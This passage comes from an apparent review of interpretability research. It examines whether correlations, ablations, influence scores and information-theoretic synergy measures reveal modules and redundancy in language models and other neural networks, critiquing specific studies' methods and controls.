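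Random masking is also a weak control. The weights in a pattern tend to be larger for units whose activity varies more, so the networks probably contain many units with large outputs. Removing these units could do great damage however they are grouped. A better control would mask the same number of units with equally variable activity, or a mix of units from different networks.

In another test, Liu, Gao and colleagues masked all units outside the networks. GPT-2 sorted news stories as well with the remaining 1,281 units, from 256 networks, as it did with all 9,216, so many units are dispensable for this task. However, the test cannot show whether any single network is a module, because it kept the 256 networks together.

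### Modules matched to topics, skills and roles

Another approach sorts neurons and texts into modules at the same time. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, applied it to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using texts from a collection of instructions. For each neuron and text, they averaged the size of the activation over the text's tokens, and they put all neurons on the same scale. Their algorithm assigned every neuron and every text to exactly one module, then repeatedly moved single neurons and texts between modules to increase a score. The score was the average activation within modules multiplied by a measure that penalised very small modules.

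The algorithm groups neurons that are active on the same texts, without calculating correlations. It averages over the tokens in each text, which removes the variation within a text. If each text is treated as a condition, the groups therefore depend only on differences between conditions. If a condition is a topic, the groups also depend on differences between texts on the same topic, and the measure corresponds to a total covariance.

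Yu, Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the average activation of each module. With 15 modules in the largest model, it was 82% accurate, compared with 79% for modules from the best standard clustering method. In the 3-billion-weight model, one of ten modules covered programming, and dividing the model into 20 modules split it into more specialised ones, such as debugging and system programming. These results show that the modules' activity reflects the topic of the text, but not that the neurons in a module work together. Testing that would require removing some of them.

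Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used pruning rather than activity to relate parts of a model to cognitive skills. They call each of a model's weight matrices a module, such as a matrix that a layer's attention heads use. They studied three models of the Llama family with about 7 billion weights each. For each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, they pruned the model by removing the weights that matter least for those questions, and recorded what fraction of each matrix remained. They had ChatGPT list the cognitive skills that each question required, then combined these lists with the pruning results to give every matrix a score for every skill.

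They then linked each pair of matrices by multiplying their scores for each skill and adding up the products. This resembles a signal covariance, with skills as the conditions and pruning scores in place of activity, but without subtracting the averages. They used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce, to group the matrices into communities.

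The causal test was to train only the community of matrices associated with a set of skills. This changed the weights more than training the same number of randomly chosen matrices, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the matrices worked best. Matrices with similar skill profiles therefore do not seem to form modules that can learn those skills by themselves.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, reported correlations between pairs of neurons. They studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, when and where. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent and the park is the location. They trained four small models on Wikipedia articles, the largest with 57 million non-embedding parameters. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the neurons' activations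 varied across test sentences. They kept the components that separated the roles and selected the five neurons with the largest weights in each.

Neurons selected for the same role had an average correlation of about 0.24, compared with 0.10 for neurons selected for different roles. These are total correlations, because Griffiths and Musolesi did not subtract an average for each role. The way they selected the neurons probably explains part of the difference. The correlation between two neurons is a sum over components:

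correlation = Σₖ c₁ₖ c₂ₖ

Here c₁ₖ² and c₂ₖ² are the fractions of each neuron's variance that component k accounts for. If one component accounts for 24% of each neuron's variance, and both neurons increase with it, it contributes 0.24 to their correlation. Neurons with large weights on the same component will therefore tend to be correlated, whether or not they perform a function together. A fairer test would select neurons using one set of sentences, measure their correlations on another, and include groups selected from components that do not separate the roles.

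The ablations gave mixed results. Griffiths and Musolesi removed the neurons for one role, trained the model to answer questions about roles, and measured its score on that role. Removing the "time" neurons reduced the score by 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points in all four models. Removing the "agent" neurons reduced it by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models but increased it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest. Removing the "location" or "manner" neurons had little effect or slightly increased the score. Each of these results comes from a single training run, although in repeated runs on GPT-2 and another family of models, the effect of removing the agent neurons changed with model size in a similar way. The models could also have learned to use other neurons during training after the ablation, so a score that didn't fall does not prove that the removed neurons had been unused.

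### Correlations within one text

The within-condition correlations closest to those of neuroscience come from Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They treated each entry of the token vectors at one layer as a unit, and correlated every pair of units across the tokens of a single text, 256 to 1,024 tokens long. If the text is the condition, these are within-condition correlations, because the calculation subtracts each unit's average for that text. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, and the largest had 14 billion weights.

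Zheng and colleagues trained a small network to predict how well a language model would predict a text, using the full table of correlations between units without first sorting the units into groups. In the three smallest language models, the correlations explained 85–91% of the variance in prediction performance across texts, while the units' activations explained only 39–43%. The correlations gave the network far more inputs, since 768 units form almost 300,000 pairs, but even the strongest 1% of the correlations explained over 60% of the variance.

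The correlations within a text contain a lot of information about how predictable it is. This may be because repetitive text is easy to predict and repeated tokens also produce repeated patterns of activity. Zheng and colleagues also identified hubs, which are units with many strong correlations, and concluded from interventions that the models use this structure. But an effect of intervening on hubs would show only that those units are important, not that a hub and its neighbours form a module.

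### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research raised a general objection to such methods in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of a model's activity, from features of the model, which its computations use. Their simplest example is a model with two inputs, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats x and y as unrelated. Anyone who studies its activations will find the curve and may think it important, but the curve comes from the data and the model doesn't use it.

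The same can happen with topics that occur together in text. Suppose that one unit is active in documents with legal language and another in documents that mention sums of money. The first only helps to predict legal terms, and the second only helps to predict digits. Each unit has an activation of 1 when its topic is present and 0 otherwise. If 10% of documents contain legal language, 10% mention money and 5% (mostly contracts) do both, then

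covariance = 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04

variance of each unit = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

correlation = 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44

This is higher than the average of 0.24 for neurons that Griffiths and Musolesi selected for the same role. In a collection where the two topics overlapped only by chance, in 1% of documents, the correlation would be zero. The model would be the same for both collections, and removing one unit would not affect what the other does.

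An untrained model is a useful control for this problem, since any structure it shows must come from the data and the architecture. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this result for features that sparse autoencoders extract from activations. Modules with recognisable topics could also appear in a random model, because even random weights turn different words into different activations.

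### Whether subtracting condition means would help

In the example with legal language and money, the analyst could sort the documents into four conditions by which of the two topics they contain. Each unit is constant within every condition, so subtracting the condition means would remove the misleading correlation completely. This only works for topics the analyst has thought of. If all contracts were a single condition, the problem would reappear on a smaller scale, because a clause about fees tends to contain both legal language and sums of money.

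The covariance across wordings, gᵢᵀ Σₙ gⱼ, still depends on the structure of the data. The sensitivities gᵢ and gⱼ belong to the model, but Σₙ describes how features of the wording vary together in the prompts. If formal prompts are also longer, a unit that responds to formality and another that responds to length will be correlated within every condition. Subtracting each condition's mean does not remove this correlation, but a researcher can control the variation by choosing prompts in which the features vary independently, or by injecting independent noise.

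Subtracting each condition's mean can also remove evidence of a real module. Suppose two neurons are necessary for addition, and each has an activation of 1 on every addition problem and 0 on all other prompts. Their total correlation is 1, but if the analyst treats addition as a condition, neither neuron varies within it and their within-condition covariance is zero. An analyst who looked only at the residuals would miss any module that switches on as a whole. In mice, neurons of the same tuning class also shared more noise, so both kinds of correlation suggested the same groups, but this need not be true of a transformer's modules.

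If legal language and money always occurred together in the data, the units for them would have the same correlations as the two addition neurons, 1 overall and none within conditions, even though only the addition neurons form a module. No analysis of these correlations could distinguish the two cases, so the researcher would need an intervention or new data in which the topics occur separately.

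*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives another case in which activity is only partly informative. Ten neurons that all respond to the same input x can jointly approximate x², and later layers use only the weighted sum of their activations that gives x². These neurons form a module, and they may well be correlated because they all depend on x. But their activations don't show which weighted sum later layers use, because that depends on the neurons' outgoing weights. Correlations could therefore identify the module without revealing what it computes.

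The post suggests using information from several layers, from gradients or from the weights as remedies. Several readers argued in the comments that researchers can already check whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and watching the output. One coauthor agreed that the post's objection is "not a knockdown argument". The objection seems decisive against inferring modules from correlations alone, but researchers could still use correlations to choose candidates for a causal test. How good those candidates are is an empirical question.

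### Shared inputs and shared effects

In small networks, units that respond to similar inputs often have different effects on the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 249 networks, each with two layers of 64 units, to recognise handwritten digits. They measured the similarity of each pair of units in a layer in several ways and clustered the units by each measure. One measure was the total covariance of the units' activity across test images. Others compared how sensitive the units were to changes in the pixels, or how changes in the units affected the output.

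Clusters from two measures usually agreed well if both measures were based on inputs or both were based on effects. Clusters based on inputs had little in common with those based on effects, though training reduced this disagreement slightly.

This finding also matters for noise correlations. For each image, the measure of sensitivity to pixels is the Jacobian product J Jᵀ, which is also the covariance that weak, independent pixel noise would produce. So even within-condition covariances from controlled noise would mainly describe the inputs that units share, and clusters based on them could differ from clusters based on the units' effects. The networks were small and the task was simple, and Lange and colleagues do not know whether the task has a modular solution. Still, their result is a reason to measure effects directly when looking for units that perform a function together.

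They also expected dropout to make the networks less modular by spreading each function over many units. Instead, it made the clusters much more distinct, because the units within each cluster became nearly identical. A high modularity score can therefore reflect duplicated units, even when the clusters don't perform different functions.

### Grouping neurons by their influence on the output

The largest search for modules in a language model starts from effects. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, along with about half a million chosen to include particular behaviours. For each prompt, they estimated the influence of every neuron on the model's most probable next token, using the activations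 at the last token of the prompt:

influence = |h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the predicted token. The product estimates how much log p would change if h were zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 has an influence of 0.6, while one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 has an influence of 0.1. In each of the first 30 layers, Shilov and colleagues kept the five neurons with the most influence on that prompt.

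Shilov and colleagues then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together in these lists. Some neurons influence so many predictions that they appear alongside almost every other neuron, so the researchers compared each count with the number expected by chance, given how often each neuron appeared. For example, among ten million prompts, two unrelated neurons that each appear in 1% of the lists should appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 31. A count of 1,500 would be 16 standard deviations above chance. If each neuron appears in 10% of the lists, the expected count is 100,000, and an extra 500 is less than two standard deviations. The researchers linked two neurons if the pair appeared together at least five times and its count was at least eight standard deviations above chance.

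The number of standard deviations is approximately the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, each recording whether a neuron is on the list, multiplied by the square root of the number of prompts. With ten million prompts, eight standard deviations correspond to a correlation of only about 0.0025. This is a total correlation, because the researchers did not group the prompts into conditions. But it relates the neurons' estimated influence on the output rather than their activity, so two neurons that are always active together will not be linked if they rarely influence the same predictions.

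Next, Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm to find groups of neurons strongly linked to one another. They ran it six times, with settings that produced groups of different sizes, and kept all groups of up to 128 neurons, which they called communities. They treated separately 17 neurons that were influential on more than 20% of prompts.

They tested the communities on another ten million prompts. For each prompt, they changed neurons at the last token and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. A community had to pass all three of these tests in the same layer or set of layers:

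| Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required divergence | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The community | At least 0.7 | The prediction depends on the community |
| All neurons except the 17 always-influential ones | At least 0.7 | The prediction depends on these layers |
| All neurons except the community and those 17 | At most 0.2 | The community can replace the rest of these layers |

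Without the second test, a community could appear sufficient simply because the layers did not matter for that prompt.

At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts. On 8.7% of prompts, a single community passed in four or more layers together, and on 3.3% in twelve or more. Groups of at most 16 neurons were enough to explain at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts. In these cases, the community explains what the neurons in certain layers contribute to the prediction, but not the whole prediction, because the attention heads and the remaining layers keep working normally.

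A language model sorted over 5,000 of the communities by function. Of these, 42% helped to complete common phrases such as "each other". Only 2.9% concerned grammar, but these covered 15% of the explained prompts. Others closed brackets, copied names from earlier in the text, or did addition and multiplication.

### Six neurons for "an"

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the community had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicted "essential", but without the community it predicted "crucial".

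When the researchers instead kept the six neurons and four of the always-influential ones and removed the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053. The prediction hardly depended on the community in some common expressions, such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" in other ways.

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts to see how the function is divided among them. They removed the other neurons in those layers, except the always-influential ones. The table shows some of the results.

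| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Of the six neurons, the one in layer 14 has by far the largest effect by itself, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference because the others compensate. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another. A researcher who removed the neurons only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

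Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A link between two neurons therefore does not show whether they can substitute for each other or perform different steps of a computation; only testing combinations of neurons can show that.

### Influence compared with activity

Shilov and colleagues also tested whether activity would have worked as well as influence. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, they changed only how they chose the top five neurons in each layer. As a baseline, they shuffled neurons between the successful communities within each layer, which preserved each community's size and the layers it covered.

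| How the top neurons were chosen | Prompts with at least one layer explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient only | 6.3% |
| Size of activation | 2.7% |
| Activation relative to the neuron's usual level | 2.5% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.9% |

Groups of neurons that were strongly active together explained no more prompts than shuffled groups, while groups that were influential together explained over three times as many. This is the most direct evidence that activity is a poor guide to modules in a language model.

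However, the comparison is a hard test for activity, because the shuffled communities contain only neurons from communities that had already passed the causal tests, which makes them a much stronger baseline than random neurons. Listing the five most active neurons in each layer is also a crude summary of activity. It misses neurons that vary together at moderate levels, and it can fill the lists with neurons that are active in most contexts. A full correlation between activations might do better, but Shilov and colleagues did not try that, or separate the variation between conditions from the variation within them.

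Using influence reduces the problem of topics that occur together, because two neurons are linked only if they affect the same prediction. In the earlier example, the unit for legal terms and the unit for digits would rarely do so. But the communities the method can find still depend on the data. A behaviour that is rare in the prompts may not produce enough links to form a community, and Shilov and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the choice of data. The causal tests do not solve this problem, because they can only reject false communities among those the method has already found.

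### What the causal tests support

An ablation can show that a set of units is important without showing that the units belong together. The masking experiments of Liu, Gao and colleagues have this limitation, since a few powerful units could cause all the damage. To test the grouping, a researcher must keep the same units and change which ones are grouped together. Shuffling the communities does this, and the fall from 9.9% to 2.9% is good evidence that the composition of the communities matters.

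The 2.9% result for shuffled groups also shows that the weakest criterion is easy to satisfy. A single powerful neuron may explain one layer on its own, whichever group it is in. Communities that explain several layers are better evidence of neurons working together, although the shuffled comparison covered only the one-layer criterion. The ablations of the "an" neurons provide even stronger evidence because they directly measured the neurons' combined effect.

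Setting thousands of neurons to zero takes a model outside its usual range of activity, as strong injected noise does. This mainly weakens the tests of necessity, because the unusual state might disrupt a prediction for reasons unrelated to what the neurons normally do. It is less likely to explain why a prediction survives when nearly all the neurons in six layers are set to zero. The evidence is therefore strong that the neurons in the "an" community can together produce the prediction.

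About 90% of the prompts remained unexplained even in a single layer, so the results do not show that a language model consists mostly of such modules. Some of these prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, and others on communities that the method missed. The tests also covered only the last token of each prompt, so they could not detect a module whose neurons act at different positions. Because the algorithm assigned each neuron to just one community at each setting, it may have split up groups that share neurons.

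The same tests could settle whether signal and noise correlations are useful for finding modules. A researcher could run a set of prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, group its neurons once by signal correlation and once by within-condition correlation, and apply the three tests to both groupings and to shuffled versions of each. If the groups based on within-condition correlation explained more prompts than their shuffled versions and included modules that signal correlation missed, separating the two kinds of correlation would be useful in language models. If they did no better than their shuffled versions, the same prompts would be better used to measure influence.

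## Whether correlations reveal redundancy in artificial networks

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six "an" neurons and found how these neurons substitute for one another. The same approach would take 1,024 tests for ten neurons and over a million for twenty, so a way to detect redundancy with fewer tests would be useful. Correlated activity is an obvious candidate, but whether it reveals redundancy depends on what redundancy means.

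### Three meanings of redundancy

Researchers may call two units redundant because they respond similarly to the same inputs, because they carry the same information about some target, or because the network can lose one of them without its output getting worse. These properties often occur together, but a pair of units can have one and lack another. The table shows the responses of four noiseless units to four equally likely stimuli.

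| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

Units 1 and 2 have a signal correlation of 0.995, but only unit 1 distinguishes A from B, and only unit 2 distinguishes C from D. Units 3 and 4 have a signal correlation of zero, yet each identifies all four stimuli, so once one unit's response is known, the other's adds no information about the stimulus.

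Whether a network can do without a unit depends on how later layers use it. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 when some feature is present and 0 otherwise, and a later unit becomes active when their sum exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, either unit is enough to activate the later one. If it is 1.5, removing either unit keeps the later one inactive. The correlation between the two units is the same in both networks, so it can't be used to distinguish them. A unit can also be dispensable even though it carries information that no other unit has, if no later layer uses that information.

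### Interchangeable groups in wide image networks

Some image classifiers that predate today's language models contain groups of neurons that are redundant in both of the last two senses. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer before the output. They kept a random subset of its neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the network's accuracy on new pictures without retraining it. They tried 500 random subsets of each size.

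Once a subset was large enough, its error followed a simple law:

error − limit ∝ 1/√w

Here w is the number of neurons kept, and the limit is the error of 20 separately trained networks combined. Quadrupling w halves the error above this limit, just as quadrupling the number of independent measurements halves the error of their average. The limit still includes mistakes that all the networks share, much as shared noise keeps the variance of a pooled response from falling to zero.

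| Task | Neurons in the layer | Neurons needed | Approximate number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | 50 | 10 |
| Pictures in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 512 | 100 | 5 |
| Pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,024 | 200 | 5 |

Doimo and colleagues call a subset of neurons a clone if it has at least the needed size. They confirmed that clones classify the training pictures almost perfectly on their own. They also fitted a linear formula to predict the whole layer's activations from a subset's. For clones, the formula explained nearly all the variance, and the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. For smaller subsets, the errors were larger and correlated because they contained features of the pictures that the subset did not represent.

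Doimo and colleagues therefore describe clones as carrying the same information and differing only by independent noise. But this "noise" is the linear formula's error, and it is the same every time the network sees the same picture. They computed its correlations across pictures, without grouping them into conditions. The result is the total correlation minus the part that the subset predicts, so it is not a noise correlation in the neuroscientist's sense.

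Correlations between single neurons could easily fail to reveal this kind of redundancy. Doimo and colleagues estimated that activity in the CIFAR-10 layer varied along only about 12 dimensions. If every neuron were a random mixture of 12 independent features, two neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.29 in magnitude, but almost any 12 neurons would together determine all the others. A search for nearly identical pairs would find few, even though most of the layer would be redundant.

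Clones appeared only when the whole network was wide; widening the last layer alone was not enough. Training also had to include weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and continue until the network made no errors on its training images, but it did not need dropout. In one CIFAR-10 network, the leftover correlations fell until the 160th pass through the training data, when the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 passes, subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error.

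On ImageNet, even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer misclassified about 8% of its training pictures and showed none of the signs of clones. Language models usually do not fit their training text perfectly either, so these results give little reason to expect clones in them.

### The information shared by two units

Shannon's information theory relates redundancy exactly to the dependence between two units. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which is 2 bits for four equally likely stimuli. The mutual information of two quantities, I(X; Y), is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Unlike a correlation, mutual information detects any kind of dependence.

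Let S be the target and R₁ and R₂ the responses of two units. Their net synergy is the information they provide together minus what each provides alone:

net synergy = I(S; R₁, R₂) − I(S; R₁) − I(S; R₂)

A negative value means that the units repeat each other's information. Each term is an entropy minus the entropy that remains once S is known. For instance, I(S; R₁) = H(R₁) − H(R₁ | S). Substituting all three and collecting the terms with and without S gives

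net synergy = [H(R₁ | S) + H(R₂ | S) − H(R₁, R₂ | S)] − [H(R₁) + H(R₂) − H(R₁, R₂)]

Each bracket is a mutual information, so

net synergy = I(R₁; R₂ | S) − I(R₁; R₂)

*Symbols and synergy in a neural code* applies this identity to pairs of spikes and concludes that two spikes are synergistic only if they share more information when the stimulus is specified than when it is not. The first term corresponds to a noise correlation, because it measures dependence with the stimulus fixed, and the second corresponds to a total correlation. Likewise, a pair of units has net synergy only if fixing the stimulus makes the units more dependent on each other.

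A standard example is a target that is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two units. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) includes a neuron that responds this way to two others. Suppose the two units are independently on or off with equal probability, and the target is "yes" when exactly one is on. Neither unit alone carries any information about the target, but together they determine it, so the net synergy is 1 bit. The identity also gives 1 bit, because the units share no information overall, but each determines the other once the target is known.

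### Why a pair cannot have net synergy about the whole prompt

In a deterministic network, the full prompt fixes every activation. If S is the whole prompt, no uncertainty about R₁ or R₂ remains once S is known, so the first term of the identity is zero:

net synergy = −I(R₁; R₂)

This can never be positive, assuming the researcher has sorted the activations into a finite number of levels. The assumption is needed because an exact continuous activation could carry infinite information about the prompt.

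In the table of four units, units 1 and 2 each provide 1.5 bits about the stimulus and 2 bits together, so their net synergy is −1 bit. Units 3 and 4 each provide 2 bits and also provide 2 bits together, so their net synergy is −2 bits. Units 3 and 4, which have a correlation of zero, are therefore twice as redundant as units 1 and 2, which have a correlation of 0.995.

Net synergy can appear if the target is coarser than the prompt. Suppose one unit detects formal prompts, another detects questions, and the two features vary independently. The units have zero net synergy about the whole prompt, but 1 bit about whether the prompt has exactly one of the two features. The network's next state is also coarser than the prompt, so two units can be synergistic about that too. A reported value for two units therefore means little unless the researcher also states the target.

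The deterministic case can also arise by accident. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) reports that all tested triples of attention heads in three language models were redundant. Bouchaffra gave the models 500 mathematics problems and recorded each head's response to each problem as the sequence of token positions that received the most attention. The value for a triple corresponds to the net synergy of two heads about the third, and it measures total dependence across problems. One triple in GPT-2 had a value of −5.403 nats (units based on natural logarithms, not bits).

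The sample was probably too small for such detailed responses. In the first layer of BERT, an older language model, almost every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the largest value that 500 problems allow. A sequence of positions differs for nearly every problem, so it works as a label for the problem. Two heads that each produce 500 different labels will reach the maximum even if they attend to unrelated things.

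The same effect makes the triples negative. If the third head's label identifies the problem, it also determines the responses of the other two heads. The first term of the identity is then zero, so the value for the triple is minus the mutual information of the other two. In GPT-2, one head had less varied responses, and the lowest mutual information among pairs was about 5.4, which matches the −5.403. The results are therefore not evidence that the heads do the same work. A fairer test would use many more prompts and a coarser response, such as the position that the last token attends to most.

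Bouchaffra also removed heads from GPT-2. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random heads. A head's score was its own entropy plus half its mutual information with each of the other heads in the layer, so heads that shared more information scored higher. If shared information made heads replaceable, the heads that shared the most should have been the safest to remove. A more likely explanation for the result is that heads with nearly constant attention patterns matter less.

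### Separating synergy from redundancy

A net synergy of zero could mean that two units have neither synergy nor redundancy, or equal amounts of both. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, tries to separate them:

I(S; R₁, R₂) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

I(S; R₁) = redundancy + unique₁

I(S; R₂) = redundancy + unique₂

Subtracting the last two equations from the first shows that synergy minus redundancy equals the net synergy. When the target is the whole prompt, any synergy between two units therefore comes with at least as much redundancy. But three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so the researcher has to add a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the minimum rule:

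redundancy = the smaller of I(S; R₁) and I(S; R₂)

The minimum rule compares amounts of information without checking whether the units carry the same information. If two independent units each encode a different bit of a two-bit target, neither repeats the other, and their contributions add. The rule still gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Williams and Beer's original rule, which takes the minimum separately for each value of the target, gives the same result here.

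Riedl and Rosas (2026) defend the method in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They argue that, without a formal criterion, claims that a whole is more than the sum of its parts are too vague to dispute. They propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a relevant outcome. One objection is that mutual information is simpler and often sufficient. Riedl and Rosas reply that mutual information mixes synergy with redundancy. They add that the decomposition helps even when nobody can calculate it fully, because it clarifies what simpler measures capture.

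They also accept that the theory does not specify which parts, target, timescale or measure of redundancy to use. No measure of redundancy can have all the properties researchers want, because some of them are incompatible. Riedl and Rosas describe the minimum rule as standard for normally distributed variables and as an upper bound on redundancy for others. For those other variables, the rule also gives an upper bound on synergy, because synergy is redundancy plus a fixed net synergy. The decomposition makes claims about synergy more precise, but a claim that relies on the minimum rule needs support from a second measure.

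### A synergistic core in language models

The largest claim about synergy in language models comes from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They gave several models 60 prompts, with tasks ranging from correcting grammar to writing dialogue, and each model generated 100 tokens in response. At every token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. In one DeepSeek model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts, they recorded the experts' outputs instead.

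For every pair of heads, they measured how well the two lengths at one token predicted the two lengths at the next. They used an extension of partial information decomposition that splits the predictive information into 16 parts. They measured redundancy as the part that both heads carry at both times, and synergy as the part that only the two heads together carry at both times. They averaged each measure over prompts and over the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by each, and subtracted one rank from the other.

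In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. This resembles a pattern in human brain scans, where redundancy dominates sensory and motor areas. In Pythia-1B, a model with public training snapshots, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually.

The ranks only compare heads within the same model, so a head ranked as the most synergistic could still have more redundancy than synergy. Riedl and Rosas also point out that the study covers only pairs of heads, so it doesn't measure information that requires three or more.

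The definition of redundancy matters here too. Riedl and Rosas, one of whom also worked on the study, say the study used the minimum rule, although its methods section gives Williams and Beer's rule. Suppose the lengths of two heads' outputs are unrelated, and each length predicts one bit of its own next value. Neither length predicts the other's next value, so the pair has no persistent redundancy. But under the minimum rule, the pair has 2 bits of persistent synergy, which is everything the two heads predict. The other 15 parts add up to zero because some are negative.

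A high rank could therefore mean that a head varies independently of the others, not that it combines information with them. Middle layers might rank high because their heads do more varied jobs. The researchers could test this by pairing each head's values with another head's values from a different response. This would preserve how well each head predicts itself but remove any relation between the heads. If the middle layers still ranked as the most synergistic, their rank would not be evidence of integration.

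### Shared text or interaction between heads

Even a perfect measure of redundancy would not show why two heads share information. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, a study of neurons in mice moving through a maze, explains that a pair of neurons can be highly redundant because both respond to the same external variable or because they excite each other. Similarly, synergy can come from dissimilar tuning or from mutual inhibition.

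In a language model, the text is a powerful external variable. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured dependence within each response, so their measure is within-condition if the prompt is the condition. But each new token in the response changes the input to all the heads. Two heads that both produce longer output vectors at punctuation marks will seem redundant even if neither affects the other. Heads that respond to the same aspects of text would also form clusters, which may be why linking heads by redundancy gave a more modular network than linking them by synergy.

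Text has a predictable order, so one head's activity can predict another's at the next token even if the two heads do not interact. For example, this would happen if one head responded to opening quotation marks and the other to the first word of a quotation. Comparing successive tokens can also miss real interactions, because a head can affect heads in later layers during the same forward pass. The time series can therefore show that heads share information, but not whether they share it because of a common input or an interaction.

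An intervention can reveal redundancy if the researcher changes one head's output while feeding the model a saved response to keep the text the same.

The comparison across training has a related weakness. If each Pythia snapshot generated its own responses, the early snapshots would have produced poor or repetitive text, so both the network and its input would have changed during training. Feeding the same text to every snapshot would show how much of the pattern comes from the network.

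### Shared information and the effect of removal

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the more synergistic heads matter more to the models. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the next-token probabilities more than removing them in random order. They then added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

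In a small mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, updating only the more synergistic half of the heads worked better than updating a random half or the more redundant half. The three choices worked equally well when the model was trained on worked solutions instead.

These experiments are better evidence than the ranks alone that the measure picks out important heads. Removing the more redundant heads also did less harm, as expected if other heads carry the same information. But the synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers, whereas the random heads came from all layers, so the layer could explain the difference. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would remove this problem. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models worked well without some of their middle layers, and suggest that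 the tasks in those studies needed little integration. If so, whether a network still works well after losing some units depends on the task as well as on which units are removed.

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, explicitly distinguish a head's information from its effect. They studied models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes describe things that are not there. They use two tests of redundancy:

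| Kind of redundancy | What the researchers replace with noise | A head is redundant if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The head's output | The layer's output hardly changes |
| Informational | The picture and the text | The head's output hardly changes |

A head can respond strongly to the picture and still be causally redundant if the rest of the layer outweighs it. Qin and colleagues therefore exclude causally redundant heads before they analyse what the others represent. Neither the causal test nor the informational test uses correlations between heads. A head is informationally redundant in their sense if it carries little information, whether or not another head carries the same information.

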